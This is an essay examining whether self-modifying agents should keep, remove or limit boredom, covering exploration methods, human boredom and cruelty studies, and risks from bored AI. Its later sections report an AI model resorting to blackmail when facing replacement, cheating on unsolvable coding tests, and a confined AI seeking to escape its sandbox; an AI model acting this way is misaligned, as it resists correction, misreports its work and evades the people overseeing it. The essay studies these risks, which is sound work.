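An agent using Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933, explores without aiming to. It picks one hypothesis about the world at random, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Then it updates its beliefs and picks again. In the example with the untried option, the agent would pick "the new option is good" with probability 0.2, and would then try that option. After ten picks, the chance that it still hasn't tried the option is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, about 11%.

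This also gets an agent out of a simple dogmatic trap. Suppose the agent gives 91% to hell and 9% to a world where the second machine pays more. It will act on the second hypothesis about once in every eleven picks, and will then learn that the hell hypothesis is false. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved a very general version of this result in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016). If the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, the expected gap between what the agent earns and what it could earn from its current position shrinks to zero.

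The drawback of Thompson sampling is that it ignores whether information is worth having. It may try the untried option on the last step, when nothing it learns can be useful. Leike and colleagues give a more striking case, in which one machine reliably pays slightly less than 1, and exactly one of many others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. If there are a hundred others and the reliable machine pays 0.99, a Bayes-optimal agent plays the reliable machine for a hundred steps and loses a total of 1 compared with the best possible result. Thompson sampling keeps trying the others in search of the one that pays 1, and loses about 50.

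Forced exploration can also be fatal. The guarantees for these agents concern the best reward available from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent in an inescapable trap meets them easily, because all its options are equally bad. Cohen and colleagues studied agents that are certain to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, including actions that could destroy it. They proved that if the environment offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever, the agent will, with probability 1, eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction, which they count as incapacitation.

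The dogmatic agent's fear is sometimes reasonable. In a world with real traps, an agent often can't tell whether an alarm is false without testing it. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor who may already know what is dangerous. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help. This is probably the most sensible approach for an agent that has a mentor.

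All this weakens the case for replacing boredom with calculation alone. An agent with a bad prior needs a mechanism that makes it explore against its own judgement, but the same judgement might lead it to delete that mechanism.

### Bonuses that fade

A middle position is to keep an exploration signal but tie it to what the agent still has to learn. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) supplement the ordinary reward with a bonus for information the agent expects to gain. They argue that a bonus that never goes away changes the task and can leave the agent with a worse policy than it would otherwise have learned. A good bonus should therefore start large and fade to zero once the agent understands its environment.

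They estimate the bonus by training several neural networks to predict what will happen next, and measuring how much the networks disagree:

bonus = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Suppose two networks predict a coin toss. If both give heads a probability of 50%, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each individual prediction, so the bonus is 0. The toss is unpredictable, but there is nothing to learn from it. If one network gives heads a probability of 100% and the other gives it 0%, the average prediction is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each individual prediction has an entropy of 0. The bonus is then 1 bit, because the toss will show which network is wrong. Like Schmidhuber's reward for improvement, this bonus doesn't reward the agent for watching static, but the agent can calculate it before acting.

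Caron and colleagues tested the bonus on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. They added noise that was stronger at high speeds and near the valley floor. An agent that planned ahead with their bonus solved the task in 18 of 20 runs, and in 17 of 20 when the noise was the same everywhere. An otherwise identical agent whose bonus was the unpredictability of the outcome solved it in 8 and 10 runs, respectively. In separate maze tests, planning without a bonus helped little, so the two seem to work best together. The combination takes more computation, which they consider worthwhile when trying things out uses a lot of resources.

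The proof that the bonus fades assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed. If the rules can change after the agent stops exploring, the agent needs a model that allows for this and becomes less certain about places the agent hasn't visited recently.

A bonus can also fade too quickly. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) studies environments with a limited number of states, where the information gained from another visit shrinks in proportion to 1/N after N visits. The error in the agent's estimate of an action's value typically shrinks only as 1/√N. After 100 visits, the information gain is about 0.01 and the error is about 0.1. If bad luck has made the best action look 0.1 worse than it is, a bonus of 0.01 won't bring the agent back to it. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that in some environments such an agent has a constant chance of abandoning the best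 action for good. Taking the square root of the information gain, with suitable scaling, fixes this.

Even after the repair, they find no advantage in seeking information for an agent whose rewards are fixed. Bonuses based on the agent's uncertainty about the rewards it can earn have guarantees that are at least as good. Seeking information has an advantage when goals depend on what the agent has experienced, as they do for an agent that sets its own goals. An agent that explored only to serve its old goal may have neglected what the new one requires, so an agent that sought information in general is better prepared. A self-modifying agent can therefore tie its exploration closely to its goals if it expects them to stay the same, but it has a reason to keep a broader interest in its surroundings if it expects its goals to change.

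## The case for keeping it as a value: a future without novelty is worth less

Yudkowsky thinks a person who lost the capacity for boredom would lose something important, even if they had a perfect method for deciding when to explore and so missed no discoveries or rewards. Whatever boredom evolved for, people now want new insight for its own sake, just as they still enjoy sex when they use birth control. He lists boredom with sympathy and consciousness among a few human qualities, and thinks the future would lose most of its value if any one of them were lost.

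He counts an activity as novel, roughly, if a person can learn something from it that their earlier insights don't cover. Change alone isn't enough, since a video game level with slightly different colours is still the same level.

### Peer and the table legs

Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), is a software copy of a man's mind and expects to live forever. Every few decades, a program called his exoself rewrites his interests to give him a new vocation, chosen at random. In one scene he has made 162,329 table legs on his lathe and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000, though his exoself will probably give him a new vocation before he gets there. He had earlier studied the human brain for 67 years, then written over three hundred comic operas, then done research in group theory, and he found each of these completely absorbing at the time.

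Peer's partner Kate asks why he can't let himself get bored with things and then move on. Peer thinks this sounds quaint. Kate does let herself get bored, and she is dissatisfied most of the time, with a decade or two of depression between her interests. Peer considers her choice as deliberate and arbitrary as his own. When she warns him that he will end up repeating himself, he offers a joke proof that he needn't. He could contemplate the number one for a hundred years, then the number two, and so on, enlarging his mind whenever the numbers got too big for it.

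In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky calls the table-leg passage horrifying. He might carve one table leg himself if he could learn something from it, but Peer learns nothing new from the 162,329th, and a mind that changes so little is hardly experiencing time. Yudkowsky thinks someone who edits himself into enjoying that might as well edit himself into enjoying tic-tac-toe.

Yudkowsky assumes that Peer carves table legs because he has used up everything better. A commenter objected that the exoself picks tasks at random, and the novel supports this. Peer argues that he would start repeating himself sooner if he were pickier.

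This makes Peer a better test of whether boredom matters in itself. He already has a mechanism that makes him switch, so he won't carve table legs forever, and he is never unhappy. If his life is still worse than it could be, the reason must be something else, such as how little he learns between switches.

Peer is an imperfect test, though, because readers may be reacting partly to what he neglects. His memory is nearly full, and he hasn't perfected the software for enlarging it because he keeps going back to making table legs. He hasn't seen Kate for almost ten years, although his interest in her is one of the few things he has chosen to keep fixed. A fairer example would be a Peer who looks after his memory, sees Kate every week, and spends the rest of his time at the lathe. Someone who finds that life just as bad probably does value novelty for its own sake.

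Some readers didn't find it bad at all. One asked whether Yudkowsky would want to carve at least four legs to make a table, and added that people can enjoy doing things without learning from them.

### Whether new insights run out

If people need new insights to live well, it matters how many there are. Yudkowsky's example in *Complex Novelty* is the Rubik's Cube. Someone solving their first cube can discover general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest in place. A second cube, even a bigger one, teaches them less. Learning therefore uses up the supply of new insights, and a smarter mind uses it up faster.

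Yudkowsky thinks a mind that runs out of challenges should become smarter, rather than stupid enough that every table leg is a challenge again, because a smarter mind can also understand more problems. A chimpanzee, for example, probably can't solve the cube at all. Suppose the number of worthwhile problems grows only with the square of a mind's size. A mind twice as large then has four times as many problems, so even if it solves them twice as fast, they last twice as long.

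Yudkowsky also mentions the Busy Beaver problem, which asks for the longest a simple computer program of a given size can run before it stops. No single method can answer this for every size, so each larger size may call for a new idea. He takes this as a hint, though not proof, that deep insights never run out, and he grants that someone might not want to spend eternity on slightly larger programs.

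That last point is more serious than he allows, because an endless supply of puzzles doesn't guarantee that there will always be something worth doing. One commenter couldn't see how solving another arbitrary mathematical problem was any better than making another table leg. The commenter also expected that people would one day copy insights directly from each other's brains. After that, only discoveries new to everyone would feel like real ones, and there might not be enough of those for everyone to make.

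A bored agent that can modify itself could end its boredom by increasing its abilities until it can take on harder problems, or by rewriting its interests, as Peer does in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. But an agent that rewrites its interests may end up content with repetitive work, as Peer is when he makes table legs at a lathe.

### Insight or just a change

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that Yudkowsky was describing a human value rather than his own. He said many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as it brings them money, status and sex. In his view, they buy a new car every year to show off their status and don't expect to learn anything from it. Someone answered that these lives look repetitive only from a distance, since even these people don't eat the same food every day or see the same film on every trip to the cinema.

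That answer shows that people like variety, but not that they want insight. Another commenter pointed out that interest in familiar things recovers, so strawberries every six months may stay about as enjoyable as before. The interest fades through satiation, the fall in an activity's value as the need behind it is met, and it recovers when the need returns. Insight is different, because nobody can discover the same thing twice unless they forget it. If people mostly want to avoid satiation, they could rotate through a few hundred pleasures indefinitely without needing a new idea.

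The button experiment by Seiler, Dan and colleagues gives mixed evidence. Participants preferred variety even when they had nothing to learn from it, but they were still very bored by the end.

One of Hanson's allies compared people who play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times with people who always need the newest Final Fantasy, a series of long role-playing games. A future designed for the second group would spend a lot of resources on novelty that the first group never asked for. A defender of Yudkowsky suggested that devoted Mario Kart players notice finer details each time, and that playing against friends adds complexity. Someone else objected that if watching the same film over and over counts as novelty, people should find another word for it. This objection seems only partly right to me, but it raises a real problem. If every repetition that people enjoy counts as novel,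 no behaviour could show that they don't care about novelty.

Another commenter thought that people value novelty more when they consider their lives from a distance than when they decide what to do today. That would explain how someone can be horrified by Peer and still watch the same comedy every night, and it would make everyday behaviour weak evidence for either side. Most people clearly want some variety, but the case that they want a steady supply of insight is much weaker.

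### Editing boredom out

*Utopic Nightmares*, an essay posted online, proposes that people in a sufficiently advanced future could remove boredom from their minds, or choose when to feel it. Boredom is useful now, partly because it drives science. But once new technology hardly improves anyone's life, the essay argues, boredom will only keep people from perfect happiness. People already accept some control over their emotions when they avoid company that makes them feel terrible. And if full control made life too predictable to be exciting, they could edit that reaction too.

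One reader of the essay objected that creativity was one of their terminal values, and that they considered living in a steady state, or in a finite set of repeating states, morally equivalent to death. They said they would rather die than accept a technology that gave them the exact thrill of discovery once there was nothing left to discover.

A literal ban on repeating states is easy to satisfy. A mind with only 300 bits of memory has about 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Peer never repeats a state, because every piece of wood has a different grain. The reader must have meant something closer to Yudkowsky's insight, which is harder to define.

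*Against Against Boredom*, a reply to the essay, tries to explain the objection with a toy model. An agent estimates V, the number of future states it can reach, and tries to make V as large as possible. If it dies, V is zero. It feels pleasure when V rises and pain when V falls, plus a constant amount c that it feels whatever happens:

R<sub>t</sub> = V<sub>t</sub> − V<sub>t−1</sub> + c

Suppose the agent can reach 1,000 states, and no small change would increase that number. While it stays there, it feels a reward of 5 at every step if c is 5 and suffers by the same amount if c is −5, which is the model's version of boredom. V is 1,000 in both cases, so raising c makes the agent feel better without improving its situation. The reply concludes that removing boredom would be wrong because it would serve people's feelings instead of their well-being.

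The reply also suggests that a negative c is useful because it drives the agent away from a spot that is only the best one nearby. It compares this to simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse position in order to find a better one further away. But this works only for an agent that stays wherever it feels good and leaves wherever it feels bad. Suppose instead that an agent plans ahead, and could spend ten steps reaching a place where V is 1,200. With c at −5, staying put gives a total of −50 and moving gives 200 − 50 = 150. With c at 5, the totals are 50 and 250. Moving is better by 200 either way, so the agent makes the same choice whatever c is.

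The model also doesn't account for what is wrong with Peer. His exoself could turn him into almost anyone, so he can reach a huge number of future states. By the model's standard he is doing very well, as long as his contentment doesn't make him neglect his options. The model is therefore a reason to keep options open, which is useful for almost any goal, but not a reason to value novelty for its own sake.

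In the discussion below the reply, the essay's defender argued that people would eventually understand their minds well enough to recognise when they were stuck, without needing boredom. Another participant answered that the only way to find out is to walk far enough away from where you are, and that the best spot can move, as it did for the dinosaurs. When the defender pointed out that the essay assumes a future with no such dangers, the participant replied that one can prove nearly anything from an assumption that strong.

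The assumption is unrealistic, but it is right for this question because it removes the practical reasons for keeping boredom. The remaining disagreement is about what people value, and neither side offered much of an argument for its answer. One reader raised a simpler objection, observing that people can avoid pain by living where nothing hurts them, without losing the ability to feel it. In the same way, filling the world with interesting things might prevent boredom, so that nobody would need to edit it out.

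### Is boredom a basic value?

In *A Case for AI Alignment Being Difficult*, Jessica Taylor doubts that boredom is a good example of a human value, because it is "fairly high level" and serves other values. Taylor prefers the example of avoiding pain, and mentions pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but don't mind it. Taylor also expects human values to overlap, much as a trained neural network can still work after losing some neurons. If so, people who lost their boredom might still care about most of the same things.

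A reader replied that everything people want, including friendship, once served evolution's ends, so having served them can't be what makes boredom instrumental. Within a single life, boredom is unpleasant in its own right, and the reader considered it a term in the brain's reward function. Fear of heights works similarly. It helps people avoid fatal falls, but they don't reason their way to it, and they would feel it even where falling was harmless.

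The other side of the discussion answered that boredom is also useful within a single life, because it leads people to skills and friendships, and that people probably learn some of their curiosity. An AI that never got bored but was otherwise like a person would be bad at open-ended work, and so unlikely to take over. The reader expected the opposite. Making such an AI as capable as possible would mean giving it boredom in its "childhood" and letting the drive fade to zero, since the AI would learn better strategies for the same job.

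The reader is probably right that boredom is more than a strategy people learn. But people don't necessarily value everything that is a term in their reward function. Chronic pain is also unpleasant in its own right, and most people who have it would gladly get rid of it. If boredom were only an unpleasant signal, removing it would be an improvement once it had no further use. Yudkowsky's claim that deleting it is a loss requires people to have a preference about how their lives go, not just a dislike of feeling bored.

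Such a preference could greatly change what a powerful optimiser does. Without it, an optimiser that adds up the value of separate days will repeat the best one every time, which is why Yudkowsky fears that a future without boredom would be a single experience replayed. The overlapping values Taylor describes would prevent this only if some of them concerned life as a whole. For example, someone who wants a friendship to grow would not be satisfied by repeating the same afternoon forever, even if they enjoyed their friend's company each time.

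### Being bored and leading a boring life

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for three hundred years. She is now bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses to take it again. Williams thinks her boredom was inevitable, because everything that could happen to a woman of her character and mean something to her had already happened. She might have escaped it by changing her character, but then it is unclear why she should look forward to the new person's life as her own. Peer changes himself this way every few decades and accepts that consequence, though he keeps a few interests fixed.

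Williams also considers removing the boredom directly. He compares boredom to perceiving how little one's surroundings offer. On this view, someone who removes their boredom still has the problem but no longer notices it.

Nick Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from having a boring life in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about a world where technology has solved all practical problems. People there could easily stop themselves from ever feeling bored, but their lives might still contain little of interest. That would be a loss only if an interesting life is worth having apart from how it feels. Bostrom doesn't treat pleasure as worthless, though. According to *Book Review: Deep Utopia* on Astral Codex Ten, the worst case in such a world is that people who can't think of anything else to do live in perfect bliss forever, and Bostrom urges readers not to dismiss that outcome too quickly.

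The reactions to Peer are the main evidence that an interesting life has this further value, and they are hard to interpret. A reader who imagines carving 162,329 table legs may be imagining how bored they would be, although Peer isn't bored. But Peer's contentment doesn't settle the question. A parent would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their children, even if they would be content afterwards. If people care about novelty in the same way, and not only about avoiding the feeling of boredom, they have a good reason to refuse Peer's exoself.

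### Agents with other values

None of this gives an agent a reason to keep its boredom signal if it doesn't already value novelty, and Yudkowsky accepts this. His paperclip maker loses nothing by its own standards when it repeats one method forever, and he imagines aliens who would happily play the best level of the best video game until the end of time. These outcomes are a loss by human standards, so people have a reason not to build such agents or hand the future over to them.

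An agent that acts on behalf of people, by contrast, should take their preference for novelty into account but doesn't have to get bored itself. For example, a program that chooses music for a listener could score each evening's selection as a whole and penalize repetition without getting bored. Deleting its own boredom signal would not harm the listener, but without the repetition penalty it might play the same song all night.

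Giving such an agent its own boredom could even make it worse at its job. Yudkowsky notes that aliens who got bored more easily than people would seem needlessly chaotic to us, and would never play one game long enough to get good at it. An agent like that might keep replacing things that people still enjoyed. The agent needs an accurate idea of how much novelty each person wants, and Hanson's examples suggest that this varies a great deal.

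The conclusion would be different if a life without novelty were worse for anyone who led it, whatever they wanted. An artificial agent whose life could go well or badly would then have a reason to keep some novelty in it even if it didn't want any. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show this, because he derives the value of novelty from human evolution. Human readers' reactions to a fictional human mind are also weak evidence of what is good for a very different mind.

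## The case for removing or limiting it: bored agents misbehave

Boredom might be dangerous even if it is useful or worth having for its own sake. In *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, Elpidorou argues that future machines will probably get bored and that people should worry about what bored machines would do. He also argues in the essay that learners need boredom.

### Elpidorou's argument

His argument goes roughly like this:

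1. An autonomous learner needs something that gets it out of unsatisfactory situations. Otherwise it might learn the same fact over and over.
2. Whatever does that job is boredom, so advanced autonomous machines will probably get bored.
3. People often do harmful things because they are bored.
4. Machines would respond to boredom in a similar way.

Therefore, boredom in advanced machines is a risk that people should prepare for.

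Elpidorou mostly assumes that machines would respond to boredom as people do, which is the weakest part of the argument. He writes that machines with boredom will misbehave, but also that the push boredom provides is neither good nor bad in itself. If so, a bored machine will misbehave only if something else about it or its situation makes misbehaviour likely.

His examples of human harm include people who set forests on fire, stole a tank or committed mass murder, supposedly out of boredom. These cases are memorable because they ended badly, and harmless responses to boredom, such as going for a walk, don't make the news. The examples therefore can't show how often boredom leads to harm.

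Elpidorou thinks that confining a superintelligent AI, which many researchers have proposed to keep it from doing damage, would make the problem worse. A learner's demand for engagement grows as it learns, but the opportunities around it may not. Suppose people lock an agent in a computer with a thousand puzzles. The better it gets at puzzles, the sooner it finishes them, and then escaping may be the only thing it hasn't tried. Elpidorou concludes that a superintelligent AI would need entertainment as well as confinement.

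None of this is an argument for deleting boredom, because an agent without it would learn less if autonomous learners really need it. Anyone who wants to remove it has to show either that the agent can learn well enough without it or that the harm it causes is bad enough to justify the lost learning.

### Pressing the button

The best-known evidence that people left with nothing to do will hurt themselves is *Just think* (Wilson et al., 2014). In one of its 11 studies, 55 students tried an electric shock, and 76% said they would pay to avoid another. Each student then spent 15 minutes alone with nothing to do but think or press a button that gave the same shock. Twenty-five pressed it (71% of the men and 26% of the women). Most of them gave themselves one or two shocks, but one man gave himself 190.

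Wilson's team thought the students were escaping the effort of entertaining themselves with their thoughts. *Is thinking really aversive?* (Fox, Thompson and colleagues, 2014) examined the students' written reasons. Of the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid the shock, 18 gave themselves at least one. Of those 18, 14 mentioned curiosity or interest, and only 4 mentioned boredom. Students who pressed the button also enjoyed the thinking period about as much as those who didn't. The shock was mild, and even those willing to pay to avoid it rated it an average of 4.12 on a nine-point scale where 5 was neutral.

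In their reply, *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) point out that they had expected people to enjoy thinking and that their data surprised them. That is a good reason to believe they weren't looking for this result, but it doesn't explain why the students pressed the button.

Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, tested the motive more directly in four experiments with 254 people. In the first, they adjusted the shock until each of 70 participants found it slightly painful, then gave them four buttons that produced the same shock, a weaker one, a stronger one, or one of random strength. Of the 70, 62 shocked themselves, and most of the participants tried every button, although someone who only wanted a break from thinking should have chosen the weakest shock. In another experiment,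 people who had help thinking pleasant thoughts shocked themselves about as much as people thinking unpleasant ones.

Eder and colleagues conclude that many participants were curious about the shocks. Boredom may have contributed, since participants in the first experiment who reported more boredom also gave themselves more shocks (rank correlation 0.31). But participants who found the period more exciting also gave themselves more shocks, and that correlation was almost as strong.

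So the shock experiments are weak evidence for Elpidorou's argument. They also suggest that deleting boredom might not prevent this kind of behaviour. A student who pressed the button to find out how the stronger shock felt would probably still press it if they were curious but not bored.

### Boredom and cruelty

There is better evidence that boredom can make people harm others. *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression* (Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 129 people sat in a cubicle and watched either 20 minutes of a waterfall or a documentary about the Alps. Next to them were a modified coffee grinder and three named maggots in cups. The experimenters told them they could shred the maggots, although the grinder didn't actually hurt the maggots. *People behave more sadistically when they’re bored* (Young, 2022) reports that 13 people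 used the grinder, 12 of whom had watched the waterfall. If the two groups were about the same size, nearly one in five of the people who watched the waterfall tried to kill a maggot, while the rest, who were presumably just as bored, did not.

The same researchers ran online experiments in which people watched a boring or an interesting video and could change another participant's pay. When people could either raise or cut the pay, boredom led to more cuts only among those who scored high on a sadism questionnaire, which covered traits such as enjoying humiliating others. When they could only cut the pay or leave it alone, boredom led to more cuts at every level of sadism, including the lowest.

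These results separate three causes that Elpidorou's examples do not distinguish. Boredom made people want something new and exciting. The available options determined whether they could get it without hurting anyone. If they could, their personality determined whether they hurt someone anyway. Boredom contributed to the harm, since people who watched the interesting video made fewer cuts. But a harmless alternative was enough to stop most people's boredom from leading to cruelty.

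This partly supports Elpidorou's worry about confinement. Someone who can only cut another person's pay or do nothing resembles an agent that has finished its puzzles but not yet tested the lock. The experiments suggest giving the agent something else to do, much as he recommends. However, the participants had a human interest in the effects of cruelty. If any new information relieves a machine's boredom, the machine might find the waterfall's splash pattern more interesting than the maggots.

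Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mostly correlational. *I enjoy hurting my classmates* (Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, 2023) found that students who were bored at school more often also reported more sadistic behaviour, with a correlation of 0.36. Boredom could be making students cruel, but students who dislike school or have little self-control might also be both more bored and more cruel.

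### The urge to escape and what people do about it

Bieleke, Ripper and colleagues (2022), in *Boredom is the root of all evil—or is it?*, tried to separate how easily people get bored from how strongly they want to escape boredom. They gave questionnaires to 636 people recruited online. One measured boredom proneness, such as whether people often don't know what to do with themselves. Another measured the urge to escape boredom, with statements such as "I'll do anything to stop feeling bored". Two more covered what people do when bored, whether useful things with long-term benefits or things they know are bad or might regret.

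The correlations were:

| | Good ways of dealing with boredom | Bad ways of dealing with boredom |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom proneness | −0.36 | 0.59 |
| Urge to escape boredom | 0.20 | 0.21 |

People who get bored easily tend to deal with boredom badly. People with a strong urge to escape boredom are slightly more likely to deal with it in both good and bad ways, as one would expect if boredom only prompts people to do something else. The two traits are only weakly correlated (0.18), and the urge to escape is closer to the signal that an agent might delete.

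But when people reported how they behave in general, the urge to escape was linked more to bad behaviour than to good. It correlated weakly, at about 0.2, with risky behaviour, harmful behaviour and excessive media use. Its correlation with good behaviour, such as exercise and keeping in touch with friends, was only 0.06, which could easily be chance. A positive link with good behaviour appeared only after the researchers adjusted for boredom proneness. They suggest that good behaviour may take more self-control than bad behaviour.

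Self-control might also explain much of the link between boredom proneness and harm. Bieleke and colleagues cite earlier studies that found correlations between self-control and boredom proneness of −0.61 to −0.74. Poor self-control may make someone both more easily bored and more likely to drink too much, without the boredom causing the drinking. In that case, removing the boredom would leave most of the problem in place.

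### Trying everything eventually kills you

Some of the danger comes from exploration itself, whatever drives it. Cohen and colleagues' theorem on fatal exploration covers agents certain to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. Its proof shows why such an agent can never permanently rule anything out.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the real environment never offers nearly maximal rewards forever, which they call the No Heaven Assumption. Suppose the agent has pulled a lever five times and then decides never to pull it again. Another possible environment behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth pull, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell from what it has seen which environment it is in. If it were in the other one, it would be forgoing the maximum reward at every step, so its behaviour would never approach the optimum there. Since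 the agent is guaranteed to approach the optimum in every computable environment, it has to pull the lever a sixth time.

The same reasoning applies to the seventh pull and every later one, and to any sequence of actions a program could carry out starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The agent therefore tries each such sequence infinitely many times.

Now suppose that one of these sequences has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried. The chance of surviving is at most 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, for 100 tries and about 0.004% for 1,000. With no limit on the number of tries, the agent can't survive forever unless it loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Losing that opportunity would be a serious handicap, because an advanced agent in the real world that can't reach anything dangerous can't do much of what it normally could.

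Boredom isn't part of the theorem, which would apply equally to an agent that explored out of curiosity or by acting randomly. Removing the agent's boredom wouldn't make it safer if another mechanism still made it try everything. An agent can also be bored without trying everything. Someone bored with their job might take up chess, then gardening, and never seriously consider jumping off a roof. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't jump, though it bothered him that he would never find out.

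The same paper also describes how a planner can reasonably stop exploring. One button always pays 0.5. Another pays nothing until some unknown step, and pays 1 from then on. At the start, the agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the second button will never pay and a 1/4 chance that it pays immediately. Each step into the future reduces the value of a reward by a factor of 0.9. On a scale where getting 0.5 forever is worth 0.5, trying the second button once at the start and going back if it fails is worth

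0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

The agent should therefore try it. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that the button never pays rises to at least 102/103. One more try is then worth at most

(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent should stop trying. It might be wrong, since the second button could start giving rewards at step 101, but the chance is too small to justify the lost reward. If the agent also had a boredom signal that kept rising while it pressed the first button, the signal would keep sending it back to the second. Here that would only waste some reward, but if the second button could destroy the agent, it eventually would. So a signal that overrides the agent's planning should at least weaken when the alternatives look dangerous.

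### Language models with dull work

Language models learn from human writing, so they might pick up human reactions to boring work. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Hall, Imas and Nguyen, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,680 sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers told agents that they were "Worker C" in a team of four and had them summarise a technical document. Half the agents got clear feedback and had their work accepted quickly. The other half had to revise adequate work five or six times, while a manager told them only that it still didn't fully meet the requirements. The researchers also varied the agents' pay, how polite the manager was, and whether poor workers might be shut down and replaced.

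Afterwards, agents from the repetitive condition were more likely to question the system they worked in, and agreed more strongly that society needs radical restructuring. The change was only about 2% to 5% on a scale from 1 to 7. For Sonnet, though, this was about 0.6 standard deviations, fairly large compared with the normal variation in its answers. Pay and the manager's manners made little difference.

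In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for future versions of themselves. New agents that read notes from the repetitive condition also became more critical of the system, even though their own work was light. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro advised its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice".

This is a change in the agents' stated attitudes, and the researchers didn't test whether it made them work less or sabotage anything. The researchers suggest the agents may have been playing the part of people who do gruelling jobs. Some of the agents also wrote as if they knew they were in an experiment.

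It is also unclear whether boredom had anything to do with it. The repetitive work came with unexplained rejections, which would probably make people frustrated or resentful before it made them bored. An experiment on boredom would need another group that did the same number of rounds but had each one accepted with clear feedback. Because an opinion survey can't show whether agents would switch to another task, the experiment would also need to let them do so. If the work gave them nothing new, agents with a boredom signal should become more likely to switch as the rounds went on.

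Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines a model's internal activity instead. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then fed the stories back into the model and identified a pattern of internal activity for each emotion. They could strengthen or weaken a pattern to see its effects, a technique called steering.

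In one test, an early version of the model worked as an email assistant and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of such scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made blackmail more common, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it less common. The patterns had similar effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model couldn't solve honestly. Sometimes strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased cheating even though the model's written reasoning still sounded calm.

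Boredom is very probably one of the 171 emotions in Anthropic's study. Anthropic's summary doesn't list them all, but Junyuan Hong's *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* repeats part of the study on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, using the same number of emotions, and "bored" is among them. The pattern for "bored" had the opposite effect on the model's word choice to the pattern for "excited".

But a model can have a pattern for boredom without having a boredom signal. It needs some representation of boredom to write about a bored schoolboy, just as it needs one of hunger to write about a hungry one. Anthropic found that the patterns mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to what the model is writing at the moment, rather than a lasting state of the model. The "desperate" pattern did rise as the model repeatedly failed at a programming task, and fell after its cheating solution passed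 the tests. A boredom signal would similarly have to rise as a task stopped yielding anything, and then make the model switch to something else. The steering results Anthropic describes involve emotions such as desperation, calm, anger and nervousness, and don't show whether the "bored" pattern does either.

Detecting the patterns is also easier than it sounds. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reproduced much of the evidence for emotion concepts with simple word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent which words tend to appear near each other. A story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and is about to be arrested contains many words that often appear near "desperate", even if it never uses that word. This result is a good objection to inferring emotion concepts from such stories, but it doesn't explain why steering changes what a model does.

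Even if steering with the "bored" pattern made one model misbehave, it might not have the same effect on another. In Hong's experiment, strengthening a positive emotion usually made Llama like the activities on offer slightly less on average, the opposite of what happened in Claude.

### Limits instead of removal

The human evidence suggests that the harm a bored agent does depends mostly on what it can do next and what it is inclined to do. Suppose a confined agent gets bored ten times a day and each time picks one of 20 activities at random. If one of those activities is looking for a way out of its sandbox, the isolated computer it runs on, the chance that it does so at least once in a day is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%.

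Halving how often the agent gets bored reduces the chance to about 23%. Removing 18 of the harmless activities to confine the agent more strictly raises it to 99.9%. If the sandbox has no way out for the agent to look for, or the agent is unwilling to look, the chance is zero no matter how bored it gets. Real agents don't choose at random, but an agent that wants to escape will look for a way out even when it isn't bored, so removing its boredom wouldn't solve the problem.

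This is a reason to limit what boredom can lead to rather than remove the signal, at least for an agent that still has things to learn. A coding agent could stop when its boredom signal crosses a threshold and ask its user what to do next. It would still notice that it was stuck, but wouldn't choose the alternative alone. Another agent could switch freely among activities that people had already checked. That would be safer than giving it a list of forbidden activities, because people can't foresee everything that might go wrong. Cohen and colleagues make a related point about human mentors. A mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if the agent tried it.

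The drawback of these limits is that the agent can't discover anything outside the approved list or without asking. Asking also works only if someone has time to answer. For a machine with one unchanging job, like the weld inspector, removing the signal may be simpler. Removal also makes sense where almost any alternative to the current activity would be dangerous.

Boredom could be difficult to remove, however, from a language model that picked it up from human writing. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions may leave the underlying patterns in place and teach the model to hide them. A model that stopped mentioning boredom could then look safer while behaving as before. It would probably be better to let the model report that a task has become pointless and give it a harmless way to stop.

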